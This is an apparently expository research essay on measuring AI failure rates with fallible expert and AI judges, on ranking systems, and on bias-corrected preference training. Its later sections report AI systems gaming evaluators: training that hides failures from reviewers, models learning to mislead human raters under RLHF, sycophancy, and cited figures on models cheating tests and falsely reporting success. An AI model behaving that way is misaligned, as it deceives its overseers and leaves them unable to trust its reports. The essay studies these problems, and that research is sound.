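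Errors in the answer key could account for part of the high correlation among frontier judges. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers were wrong and that every judge correctly rejected them. Judges with a measured accuracy of 92% and otherwise independent errors would then show an error correlation of 0.36. If 5% were wrong, the correlation would be 0.61, which is higher than Hossain and colleagues measured. They found that flipping random reference labels had little effect, but they tested this on the open-weight panel, whose judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong reference answers hardly matter. Someone would have to recheck the key to tell whether strong judges share mistakes or share correct answers that the key lacks.

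A model that correctly represents the dependence between judges can do better than one that ignores it. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, but nearly all of them sometimes give the same wrong answer. A method that treats the judges as independent counts that agreement as overwhelming evidence, so its error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges vote. A method with a correct model of how the judges influence or resemble one another can detect the pattern, and its error rate falls to zero as judges are added. Their own method, which estimates the dependence, also beat the standard ones on three real datasets. But by the proof above, the dependence can't be learned from the labels without some restriction on its form.

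### Do experts and models make the same mistakes?

In the running example, dependence between the judges matters less than dependence between the judges and the experts. Dawid–Skene returned the true 10% for the panel of one expert and two judges. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56 but remained unrelated to the expert's, the estimate would rise only to 10.8%. If the judges instead caught just 10% of hidden failures, as the experts do, the estimate would fall to 5.1%.

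The closest evidence comes from studies of people and models answering the same questions, rather than experts and judges grading the same outputs. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), online participants and language models answered everyday reasoning problems and tended to get the same ones wrong. In 15 of 22 kinds of problem, a small model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual participants about as well as the participants matched one another.

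By contrast, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people were least accurate on mathematical problems (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%), whereas models scored 98% on mathematics and 83% on images. The number of people who solved a question did not predict the number of models that would. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final exam kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved, so difficulty for people varied little.

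The overlap between human and model errors may shrink as models improve. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, and most models did worse on puzzles that people found hard. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 47% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct and 18% of those for which all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group, so a strong judge may well catch failures that a whole panel of experts misses. The puzzles had an answer key to confirm that the model was right. A developer has no such key when a judge flags an output that every expert passes, and so cannot tell from the labels whether the judge has found a hidden failure or raised a false alarm.

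## Do expert errors cancel when two systems are compared?

Developers often care less about a system's exact failure rate than about whether it is better than another system. Fallible experts will still rank two systems correctly if their error rates are the same on both, although the measured gap will be too small. Their use is often defended on the grounds that their errors affect both systems, but the worse system can look better if the two fail in different ways or if both are more accurate than the experts.

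### The same error rates on both systems

If a share f of a system's outputs are failures, the share that experts flag is

mean(H) = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × f.

Subtract one system's figure from another's, and the false-alarm rate that stands alone drops out:

measured gap = (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true gap.

The experts in the running example catch 50% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of sound outputs, so they shrink every gap in failure rates to 0.49 of its true size. Suppose that an improved version of the system fails on 5% of outputs instead of 10%, and that the experts still miss half of its failures. They would report a failure rate of 3.45% for the improved version and 5.9% for the original. They rank the two versions correctly, but report a gap of 2.45 percentage points when the true gap is 5. The developer would see a fall of about 42% in the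 failure rate, when it has actually halved.

A smaller gap is also harder to detect. If the developer compared the systems without a judge, using 1,000 expert labels for each, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.6 to 4.3 points, which excludes the true gap. With perfect experts, it would run from about 2.7 to 7.3 points. The developer would need roughly 2.7 times as many labels to tell the systems apart as clearly as with perfect experts.

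Fiedler derives the same formula for AI judges. The developer could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the shrinkage factor, but calculating that factor requires the experts' catch rate, which the developer doesn't know.

### Different kinds of failure

The share of failures that experts catch depends on the mix of failures, which can differ between systems. For example, a rival system could have few visible failures and many hidden ones.

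| System | Visible failures | Hidden failures | True failure rate | Experts would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5.9% |
| Improved version | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 3.45% |
| Rival | 2% | 13% | 15% | 3.95% |

The rival system fails 50% more often than the original, but its estimated failure rate is a third lower. More expert labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

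The experts haven't favoured the rival. They catch 90% of visible failures and 10% of hidden ones whichever system produced them, so hiding the systems' names would change nothing. Their overall catch rate is 50% on the original and 21% on the rival only because the rival's failures are mostly hidden. With these experts,

measured rate = 1% + 0.89 × visible failures + 0.09 × hidden failures,

so one visible failure counts about as much as ten hidden ones. A new version that fixed one visible failure and introduced nine hidden ones would get a better score.

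A mix of failures like the rival's is plausible. Users and testers notice a crash sooner than a security flaw, so developers probably fix visible failures first. Training on expert scores can shift the mix further.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the ranking is correct if the bias for every system is less than half the smallest true gap between systems. Experts' overall accuracy is weak evidence that this condition holds. Experts who are right about 95% of each system's outputs could overstate one failure rate by 5 points and understate another by 5, so the order is only guaranteed for systems more than 10 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and for them Dorner and colleagues put the required agreement above 99%. This is a worst case, and most experts' errors will not differ this much between systems.

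Fiedler found a real reversal among AI judges. The test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. By the key, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. They accepted at least 97% of Qwen's correct responses but only about 75% of Gemma's, and so placed Gemma 12 to 13 points behind. (Some of the rejections may have been fair criticism of thin reasoning, since a response counted as correct if its final answer was.)

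Correcting each model's score with labels for its own answers restored the right order, though it exaggerated Gemma's lead. Correcting both scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers widened the reversal to 22 to 33 points. A developer therefore needs separate expert labels for each system's answers. But these labels only remove differences in the judge's errors. If the experts' errors had differed between the two models as much as these judges' errors did, the corrected comparison would have reproduced the reversal.

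Errors sometimes cancel by luck. On law questions, one of Fiedler's judges overrated both models by about 39 points but measured the gap between them as 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. This was luck because if that judge's error rates had been the same for both models, they were high enough to shrink the gap to less than half a point. The other judge was more accurate but ranked the models in the wrong order, although not by a statistically significant margin.

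### Systems that are more accurate than the expert

Dorner and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, a judge will exactly reverse the ranking of systems that are strictly better than it, meaning systems that are right on every question the judge gets right and on some that it gets wrong. The proof also holds for a human expert.

Take 100 yes-or-no questions, of which an expert gets 90 right, and use the expert's answers as the key. A system with 94% accuracy is right on those 90 and on 4 of the expert's 10 mistakes. It loses a point for each of the 4, because its right answers don't match the key. On the other 6, the system and the expert are both wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, they must have given the same one, and the system gets a point for each. It scores 96%. In general,

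score = expert's accuracy + (1 − system's accuracy).

| System's true accuracy | Score against the expert |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 94% | 96% |
| 98% | 92% |
| 100% | 90% |

The rows for 80% and 90% extend the example to systems that are right only where the expert is right. As accuracy increases, the score rises until the system matches the expert and then falls, so a perfect system gets the same score as one that is wrong 20% of the time.

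The expert makes the same mistakes as the three best systems, so the expert misses all of their real failures, and also flags some of their correct answers. The catch rate is therefore zero, below the false-alarm rate, and the expert's scores preserve the true order of the systems only when the catch rate is the higher of the two. A bias-corrected estimate would centre on the scores in the table, whichever judge is used.

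The result depends on having only two possible answers. With more options, the system and the expert can be wrong in different ways. If their wrong answers matched half the time, the three best systems would score 93%, 91% and 90%. If they never matched, all three would score 90%. The reversal weakens, but the better systems still don't score higher.

The other assumption is that the systems are strictly better, and real systems also make mistakes that experts don't. Let r be the share of questions where the system is right and the expert wrong, and e the share where the system is wrong and the expert right. On yes-or-no questions,

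true accuracy = expert's accuracy + r − e

score = 1 − r − e.

A system that stops making mistakes the expert would have avoided lowers e, which raises both its accuracy and its score. A system that correctly answers more of the questions the expert gets wrong raises r, which raises its accuracy but lowers its score. If a new version lowers e by 3 points and raises r by 2, its accuracy rises by 5 points and its score by 1. The more accurate version gets the lower score only if most of its gain comes from questions the expert gets wrong. That becomes more likely as systems improve, because a system that rarely errs where the expert is right has little left to gain there.

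Dorner and colleagues argue that the assumption is roughly realistic, citing earlier work in which better classifiers were right on most of the items that worse ones got right. To test a realistic case, they ranked ten leading models of July 2024 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, with the answers of Llama 3 70B as the key. Llama's answers were 79% accurate, and the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. Human experts probably fit the assumption less well than another model does, because people and models often find different questions hard. The proposition also fits an answer key written in advance better than it fits a review, since an expert who reads a sound argument may notice their own mistake.

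A system can also gain by sharing the expert's mistakes, as the larger classifiers did in the 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues.

### Speech transcription

Evaluators in two fields have already had to assess systems that rival their human references. In speech transcription, the usual measure is the word error rate, which counts the differences between a system's transcript and a reference transcript. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) describes the first claim, in 2017, that a system had matched people at transcribing conversation. Professional transcribers had error rates of 11.3% and 5.9% on two parts of the test, and the system had 11% and 5.8%. But human transcribers also produced the reference, so both sets of figures include the reference's own errors, and differences of 0.3 and 0.1 points are too small to settle who was more accurate.

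A recording can also have more than one valid transcript. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 systems on stuttered speech, scoring each against a verbatim transcript that included every repetition and against the sentence the speaker intended. The systems' ranking depended on which transcript was used. Scoring only against the intended sentence favors systems that delete repetitions, which may suit someone dictating an email but not a speech therapist. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, compared a script that people read aloud with a transcript of what they said. On quiet English recordings, switching from the script to the transcript lowered the error rates of systems in their verbatim setting by 2.2 to 4.0 points.

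### Machine translation

Automatic scoring of translations traditionally measures how closely a system's output resembles a professional translator's. Human raters sometimes judge systems against such a reference too, but then they can't judge the reference itself, so it's impossible to find out whether a system has beaten it. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that this happened in the German-to-English part of the 2019 contest at WMT, the field's main annual conference.

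Some early claims that machine translation had caught up with human translation came from rater error that differed between the two. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that crowdworkers underrated human translations. When professional translators marked individual errors instead, the human translations ranked first by a large margin.

The translation systems later caught up. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT contests in which raters had marked errors in both the human references and the systems' output. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error.

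Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat them in 10. From English into Russian, raters gave Gemini 83.4 points out of 100 and the human translator 70.5. From English into Icelandic, they gave Gemini 77.6 and the human translator 87.5.

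These results don't show that machines outdo the best translators. Kocmi and colleagues caution that raters may have had stylistic preferences, and that the contest's translations don't get the editing that published or sworn translations do. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 documents. The official raters had probably underrated the human translation and overrated two of the systems, but Gemini still came out clearly ahead of the human.

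References that are worse than the best systems can mislead in several ways. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) explains that translators tend to write simple prose that follows the source closely, so systems that imitate this style may score well regardless of quality. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in the references with other names to test the effect of factual errors, up to 8 of the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine systems changed direction. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the swap also raised scores on one simple text-overlap metric by 43 points on average, far more than changing a few names should.

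### What translation evaluators did next

One response was to improve the references. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) proposed commissioning translations better than the usual professional standard, so that evaluators could still measure excellent systems. This works only until systems reach the new standard.

WMT's organisers moved towards having people rate the systems' outputs directly, alongside the human translation. In 2025, they also chose harder texts, using a model that predicts how difficult a text is to translate. They still used automatic scores to choose which systems the raters saw, and these scores were not equally fair to all systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on these scores in nearly every language pair, but the human raters placed it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be because its developers used similar metrics in training.

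For the following contest, WMT (2026) planned human ratings for almost every submitted system, in a format that compares systems with one another. It encouraged translators to edit machine output instead of starting from scratch, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. In effect, the organisers stopped treating a professional's own translation as the standard and relied on people's judgements of the translations they were shown. That works if people can recognise a translation better than one they would have written. But their errors could still differ between systems, as the crowdworkers' did.

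In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used machine translations as references where no human ones existed. They translated each document with seven models, selected a translation using automatic metrics that need no reference, and had GPT-5.5 repair some of the weak selections. An automatic check found that early versions of the selection method had picked fluent text in the wrong language for 154 of 3,277 documents, often Russian instead of Kazakh. A penalty based on language detection fixed this.

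To test the substitutes, Kanojia and colleagues used 1,363 segments that also had a human translation. They ranked 30 systems by how similar their output was to each kind of reference, then compared the rankings with human ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones. This is encouraging, although the test covers only one simple similarity metric.

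But the substitutes were biased toward GPT-5.5, which had produced 23% of them. It scored highest of all systems against them, though it came eighth in the human ratings. Overall rankings can therefore look sound even when the substitutes inflate the score of a system that helped produce them.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* checks for this kind of favouritism. Its reference for spoken words started from a draft based on where the transcription systems agreed. The researchers rebuilt the reference once without each of the eleven systems, keeping only the edits that the other ten would still have proposed. Leaving out a system's vote never raised that system's error rate by more than 0.3 points, so the reference did not noticeably favour any one of them. The check would not reveal a mistake that most of the systems shared.

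## What happens when a system is trained on expert-corrected scores?

A system trained on expert-corrected scores learns to produce work that the experts would approve. This usually improves the work, because experts approve good work more often than bad. But the training also rewards failures that the experts overlook, so it can lower the measured failure rate without lowering the true one.

### Putting the correction into the training objective

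Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

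In both cases, the developer minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels. Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often have an AI judge label most of the pairs, and the trained system then picks up the judge's biases. The remedy has the same form as the bias-corrected estimate:

corrected loss = (loss with judge labels, over the many) + (loss with human labels − loss with judge labels, over the few)

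As before, the judge's part cancels on average, which leaves the loss that the developer would have calculated with human labels on every pair.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) build this correction into DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. The human-labelled pairs often come from an older dataset and the judge-labelled ones from the model in training, so the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that the current model is likely to produce. Xia and colleagues prove that, as both sets of labels grow, the trained model approaches the one that unlimited human labels would have produced, provided the weights are accurate. This takes fewer human labels when the judge disagrees with people less often.

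Their second method estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the starting model's. Unlike DPO, it doesn't assume that people choose by comparing a single quality score for each answer. For a fixed model, they prove that a version of this estimate is as precise as any standard method can be in large samples, provided the judge's predictions of human preferences become accurate. The guarantee for training is weaker because it includes a term for how far the optimiser falls short of the best model, and the theorem does not imply that this term vanishes.

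*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that estimates its target correctly if either its model of people's preferences or its model of how the answers were generated is right. This "double robustness" doesn't extend to mistakes in the human labels, which define the target.

Xia and colleagues tested their methods with judges that they had deliberately biased towards the first answer, longer answers or the judge's own style. With trusted labels on 20% of the pairs, corrected DPO did better than DPO trained on the uncorrected mixture of labels on all three tasks. In the summarization task, its summaries beat the reference summaries 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the model trained on the mixture and 81.6% for a model trained only on trusted labels.

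Other AI models supplied those trusted labels. For summaries and dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for the human annotators and also judged the results. Gains were mostly smaller under a second judge, GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training. For the second method's summaries, the win rate rose from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as judge but fell from 67.7% to 67.0% with GPT. The drop is within the margin of error, but the difference between the judges suggests that some of the gain came from learning Haiku's preferences.

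### Accepting some bias in exchange for precision

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from a weakness of the unbiased correction. Training proceeds in small steps, and each step follows an estimate of the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Frankel and colleagues prove that the noise in an unbiased estimate of that direction almost always has a floor set by the number of human labels, and that more judge labels can't lower it. Their method gets below the floor by letting in some of the judge's bias. On average, it moves in the direction

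a × (direction from human labels) + (1 − a) × (direction from judge labels).

Setting a = 1 gives the unbiased correction. With plenty of judge labels, the value that minimizes the expected squared error is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the difference between the two directions, n is the number of human labels, and S is the part of the human labels' variance that the judge's labels can't explain. The method leans on the judge when human labels are scarce or the judge nearly agrees with them, and on people when the judge strongly disagrees. B and S are unknown, so a program adjusts the mixture during training. Frankel and colleagues prove that, over a long run, it does about as well as the best fixed mixture.

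One test of ABC-Align used human preferences for 1% of the pairs and, for the rest, a simulated judge that was wrong at random on 20% of them. A reward model trained with ABC-Align predicted 77% of held-out human preferences, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the human labels alone. In a test with DPO, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with human labels on 5% of the pairs, while training on human labels alone reached 68% with six times as many human labels.

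B measures disagreement with the human labels, so a judge that is right where experts are wrong counts as biased. We can apply the same rule to the failure rate in the running example, where the experts report 5.9%, the judge's figure is 11.3% and the truth is 10%. The 5.4-point gap between them is large compared with the sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the rule puts 99% of the weight on the experts' figure, and the estimate centres on about 6.0%.

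### What the guarantee covers

Xia and colleagues explicitly aim for the answers that a human evaluator would prefer, and Frankel and colleagues for the lowest expected loss under the human labels. If the developer wants answers that people like, the papers' guarantees are sound, just as an editor's considered verdict settles a question of house style. The guarantees can also cover correctness when the trusted source is reliable. In one ABC-Align experiment, that source was an automatic check of answers to school mathematics problems.

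The guarantees are weaker when human preference stands in for something else, such as whether a program is secure. Suppose a reward model gives each output a score m, which is positive if it puts the chance of failure above one half and negative if below. With the logistic loss, the standard choice for reward models and DPO,

expected loss with expert labels = expected loss with true labels − mean((H − T) × m).

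The last term is the experts' error, which the correction does not remove. Minimizing the loss raises m on sound outputs that experts wrongly flag and lowers it on failures they miss.

This formula also shows that some errors that cancel in an average, such as equal numbers of misses and false alarms, may not cancel in training, because it multiplies each error by the score of its own output. If the missed failures share a feature the reward model can detect, and so do the wrongly flagged outputs, the model will learn both mistakes.

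### How optimisation changes the failures

Random errors do much less harm in training than in measurement. Experts who mislabel 5% of outputs at random approve 95% of the sound outputs and 5% of the failures, so a system still has to avoid failures to maximize approval. In measurement, the same errors would make a failure rate of 10% look like 14%.

The experts in the running example approve 99% of sound outputs, 90% of hidden failures and 10% of visible ones. Fixing a visible failure raises the chance of approval by 89 percentage points, hiding it raises the chance by 80, and fixing a hidden failure raises it by only 9. These experts prefer sound work to hidden failures, so a system that could easily produce sound work would learn to do so. But hiding a visible failure earns about nine-tenths of the reward for fixing it, and is often easier. For example, a system can change a program that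 crashes on unusual input so that it returns a plausible wrong number instead. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the human evaluators.

The table shows two possible outcomes of training. In the first, training fixes failures in proportion to how often experts flag them, so it removes 90% of the visible failures and 10% of the hidden ones. In the second, training turns every visible failure into a hidden one.

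| | Visible failures | Hidden failures | True failure rate | Experts would report | Experts' catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5.9% | 50% |
| Training fixes what experts flag | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5% | 1.9% | 18% |
| Training hides visible failures | 0% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% | 10% |

The experts report the same improvement in both cases, but the true failure rate halves in the first and doesn't change in the second.

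The developer couldn't detect the difference by collecting new expert labels. In a new random sample of 1,000 outputs after the second kind of training, the experts would flag about 19. With the best weight on the judge, the 95% interval would run from about 1.1% to 2.7%. Knowing the experts' true error rates from before the training wouldn't help either. The Rogan-Gladen formula would give 1.8% using the earlier catch rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 1%, but the catch rate has since fallen to 10%.

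If the judge still caught 95% of failures, it would still report 11.3%, and its gap with the experts would widen from 5.4 points to 9.4. A developer who tracked the gap would know that something had changed, but not necessarily what, because the gap would also widen if the training had produced sound outputs that the judge wrongly flagged as failures.

The situation is worse when experts prefer the wrong answer. If an answer key is wrong, only a wrong answer earns the reward, so a more capable system will learn the error more reliably. Training can reward flattery in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research in which human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies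 Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which such preferences in the training data skew the reward and then change the system's behaviour.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that do research on AI safety. Even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone, training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people rarely make and so don't look for, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

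Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure how strong it is. They do cite figures on how current models behave when a coding task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They also say that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their argument doesn't depend on training making a system worse. In the middle row of the table, training creates no new failures and fixes half of the old ones, but the experts' catch rate still drops from 50% to 18%.

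### The 2024 experiment on misleading answers

The best-known test with human evaluators is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks where the researchers could check whether the output was correct. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

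For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models in turn, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest. They then recruited 35 people with reading experience and 10 students who knew the programming language. These evaluators checked outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and earned more if they were right.

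Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that the evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward model and from 53% to 30% with the second. For programs, the share fell from 70% to 52%, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

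The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have been responsible.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that the training setup was unrealistic. The software had cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), to fewer than 500. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't reward correct answers as such. The language model usually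 couldn't work them out either, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to score better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then retrained with a newer model and restored the full passages, using the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that task or repeat the human study.

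Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper didn't mention it and presented the setup as standard practice.

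The critique questions how often ordinary training has this effect much more than whether it can. Real evaluators did approve more wrong answers after training. The rerun suggests that a system will mostly learn to give right answers when it has the information it needs, because that's the easier way to earn approval. The original results are probably a better guide to tasks where the system can't find the right answer and the raters can't check it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

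### Can a system do better than its supervisors?

One reply to these worries is that neural networks tolerate bad labels well. Rolnick and colleagues showed in 2017 that a classifier of handwritten digits can learn from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. This works as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one, because the random labels are spread across the digits while the correct ones agree.

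That condition does not hold for hidden failures, where the wrong label is nine times as common as the right one. If a classifier could distinguish the three kinds of output in the running example and learned the experts' most common label for each, it would pass every hidden failure and give a failure rate of 5.0%, just as a large panel's majority vote would.

A stronger reply is that a capable model may already be able to do the task and need the labels only to show what is wanted. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its confident answers even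 when they differed from the weak model's. But the method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

The experiment used a real model's errors, not just random noise. But Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing. A model that can predict which security flaws reviewers overlook could fit their labels better than one that only looks for flaws. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, larger classifiers likewise matched wrong labels better than smaller ones did.

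*ABC-Align* provides newer evidence on learning from systematically biased supervisors. In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues used weaker reward models as judges, whose errors clustered on stylistic features such as length and formatting. The student had human labels for 5% of the pairs and judge labels for the rest.

| Judge's agreement with people | Student's accuracy, labels simply pooled | Student's accuracy, ABC-Align |
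|---|---|---|
| 82% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 64% | 73% |

None of the students trained on pooled labels did better than their judge, but two of the three trained with ABC-Align did. Training only the student's final layer may have limited how far it could generalize. Small differences in these results deserve caution, because ABC-Align had a 5-point advantage over human labels alone even with an untrained judge that agreed with people only half the time, which the paper's theory doesn't predict. The experiment shows that a few trusted labels can stop a student from copying a biased judge, but it can't show whether a student would become less biased than the people, because their preferences served as the correct answers.

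A system trained by fallible experts may learn to do the task properly or learn to produce what the experts approve, and nobody can directly measure which it has learned without a better way to evaluate the work. Bowkis and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty with relying on generalization. In the running example, the experts would report a failure rate of 1.0% for a perfect system, all of it false alarms, and 1.9% for a system with hidden failures in a tenth of its outputs. With 1,000 expert labels for each system, that difference would usually be too small to be statistically significant.

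## What happens on tasks that no expert can judge?

Experts who miss hidden failures can still tell some good work from bad, but on harder tasks they may have no idea whether an output is right. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on such tasks scalable oversight, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate performance on them. An expert who has to label such an output can guess, trust the system or decline to answer, and the developer can't learn from any of these responses how often the system fails.

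Suppose experts can judge 70% of a system's outputs, they label those correctly, and 5% of those outputs are failures. These failures make up 3.5% of all outputs. The experts can't judge the other 30%, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if none of them fail, to 33.5%, if they all do. The failure rate in the experts' labels depends on how they handle that 30%.

| What experts do with outputs they can't judge | Failure rate in their labels |
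|---|---|
| Flag half of them at random | 18.5% |
| Trust the system and pass them all | 3.5% |
| Flag everything they can't follow | 33.5% |
| Leave them unlabelled | 5% |

### Guessing

Experts who guess flag sound outputs as often as failed ones, so their catch rate equals their false-alarm rate. The earlier formula for mean(H) multiplies the true failure rate by the difference between these two rates. That difference is now zero, so mean(H) doesn't depend on the true rate. Experts who flag half of the difficult outputs at random will report a 50% failure rate whether all of those outputs fail or none do. The corrected estimate centres on 18.5% in either case. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't recover the true rate because it would divide by zero.

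People who know a little can be almost as uninformative. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers. Before getting any help, the participants were right 55% of the time, and only 60% of the time when they said they were doing more than guessing. Reviewers with a catch rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 45% would report a failure rate of 46% for a system that fails 10% of the time, and 50% for one that fails half the time.

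### Deferring to the system

An expert who can't check an answer may accept it because the system is usually right. The expert's label then records whether the system was convincing. A system can lower its measured failure rate by arguing more persuasively, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training on human approval can teach it to do this.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on how people judge answers from a system that knows more than they do. In the first, 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They stated how probable each answer was, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then stated their probabilities again. GPT-3.5 answered three of each participant's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

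Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answer every time. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far (in log-odds) as when it was right. Each of the 192 participants had one case in which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. For 20 of the 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Forty of the 72 caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

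If we count each participant's final answer as a verdict on the model's answer, participants caught about 38% of the model's errors and rejected about 18% of its right answers. Their verdicts would give a failure rate of about 23%, close to the true 25%, but only because misses and false alarms happened to balance. With the same error rates, they would report a failure rate of about 19% for a model that fails 5% of the time and 28% for one that fails half the time.

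Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both answers. This resembles one round of debate, a method that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also tests with human participants. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. But in an analysis Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, participants who read the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong.

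The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

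Participants' research made them, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have trusted the model's conclusion more whenever they found support for any of its claims. But online sources may also mislead people on the same questions that mislead a language model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

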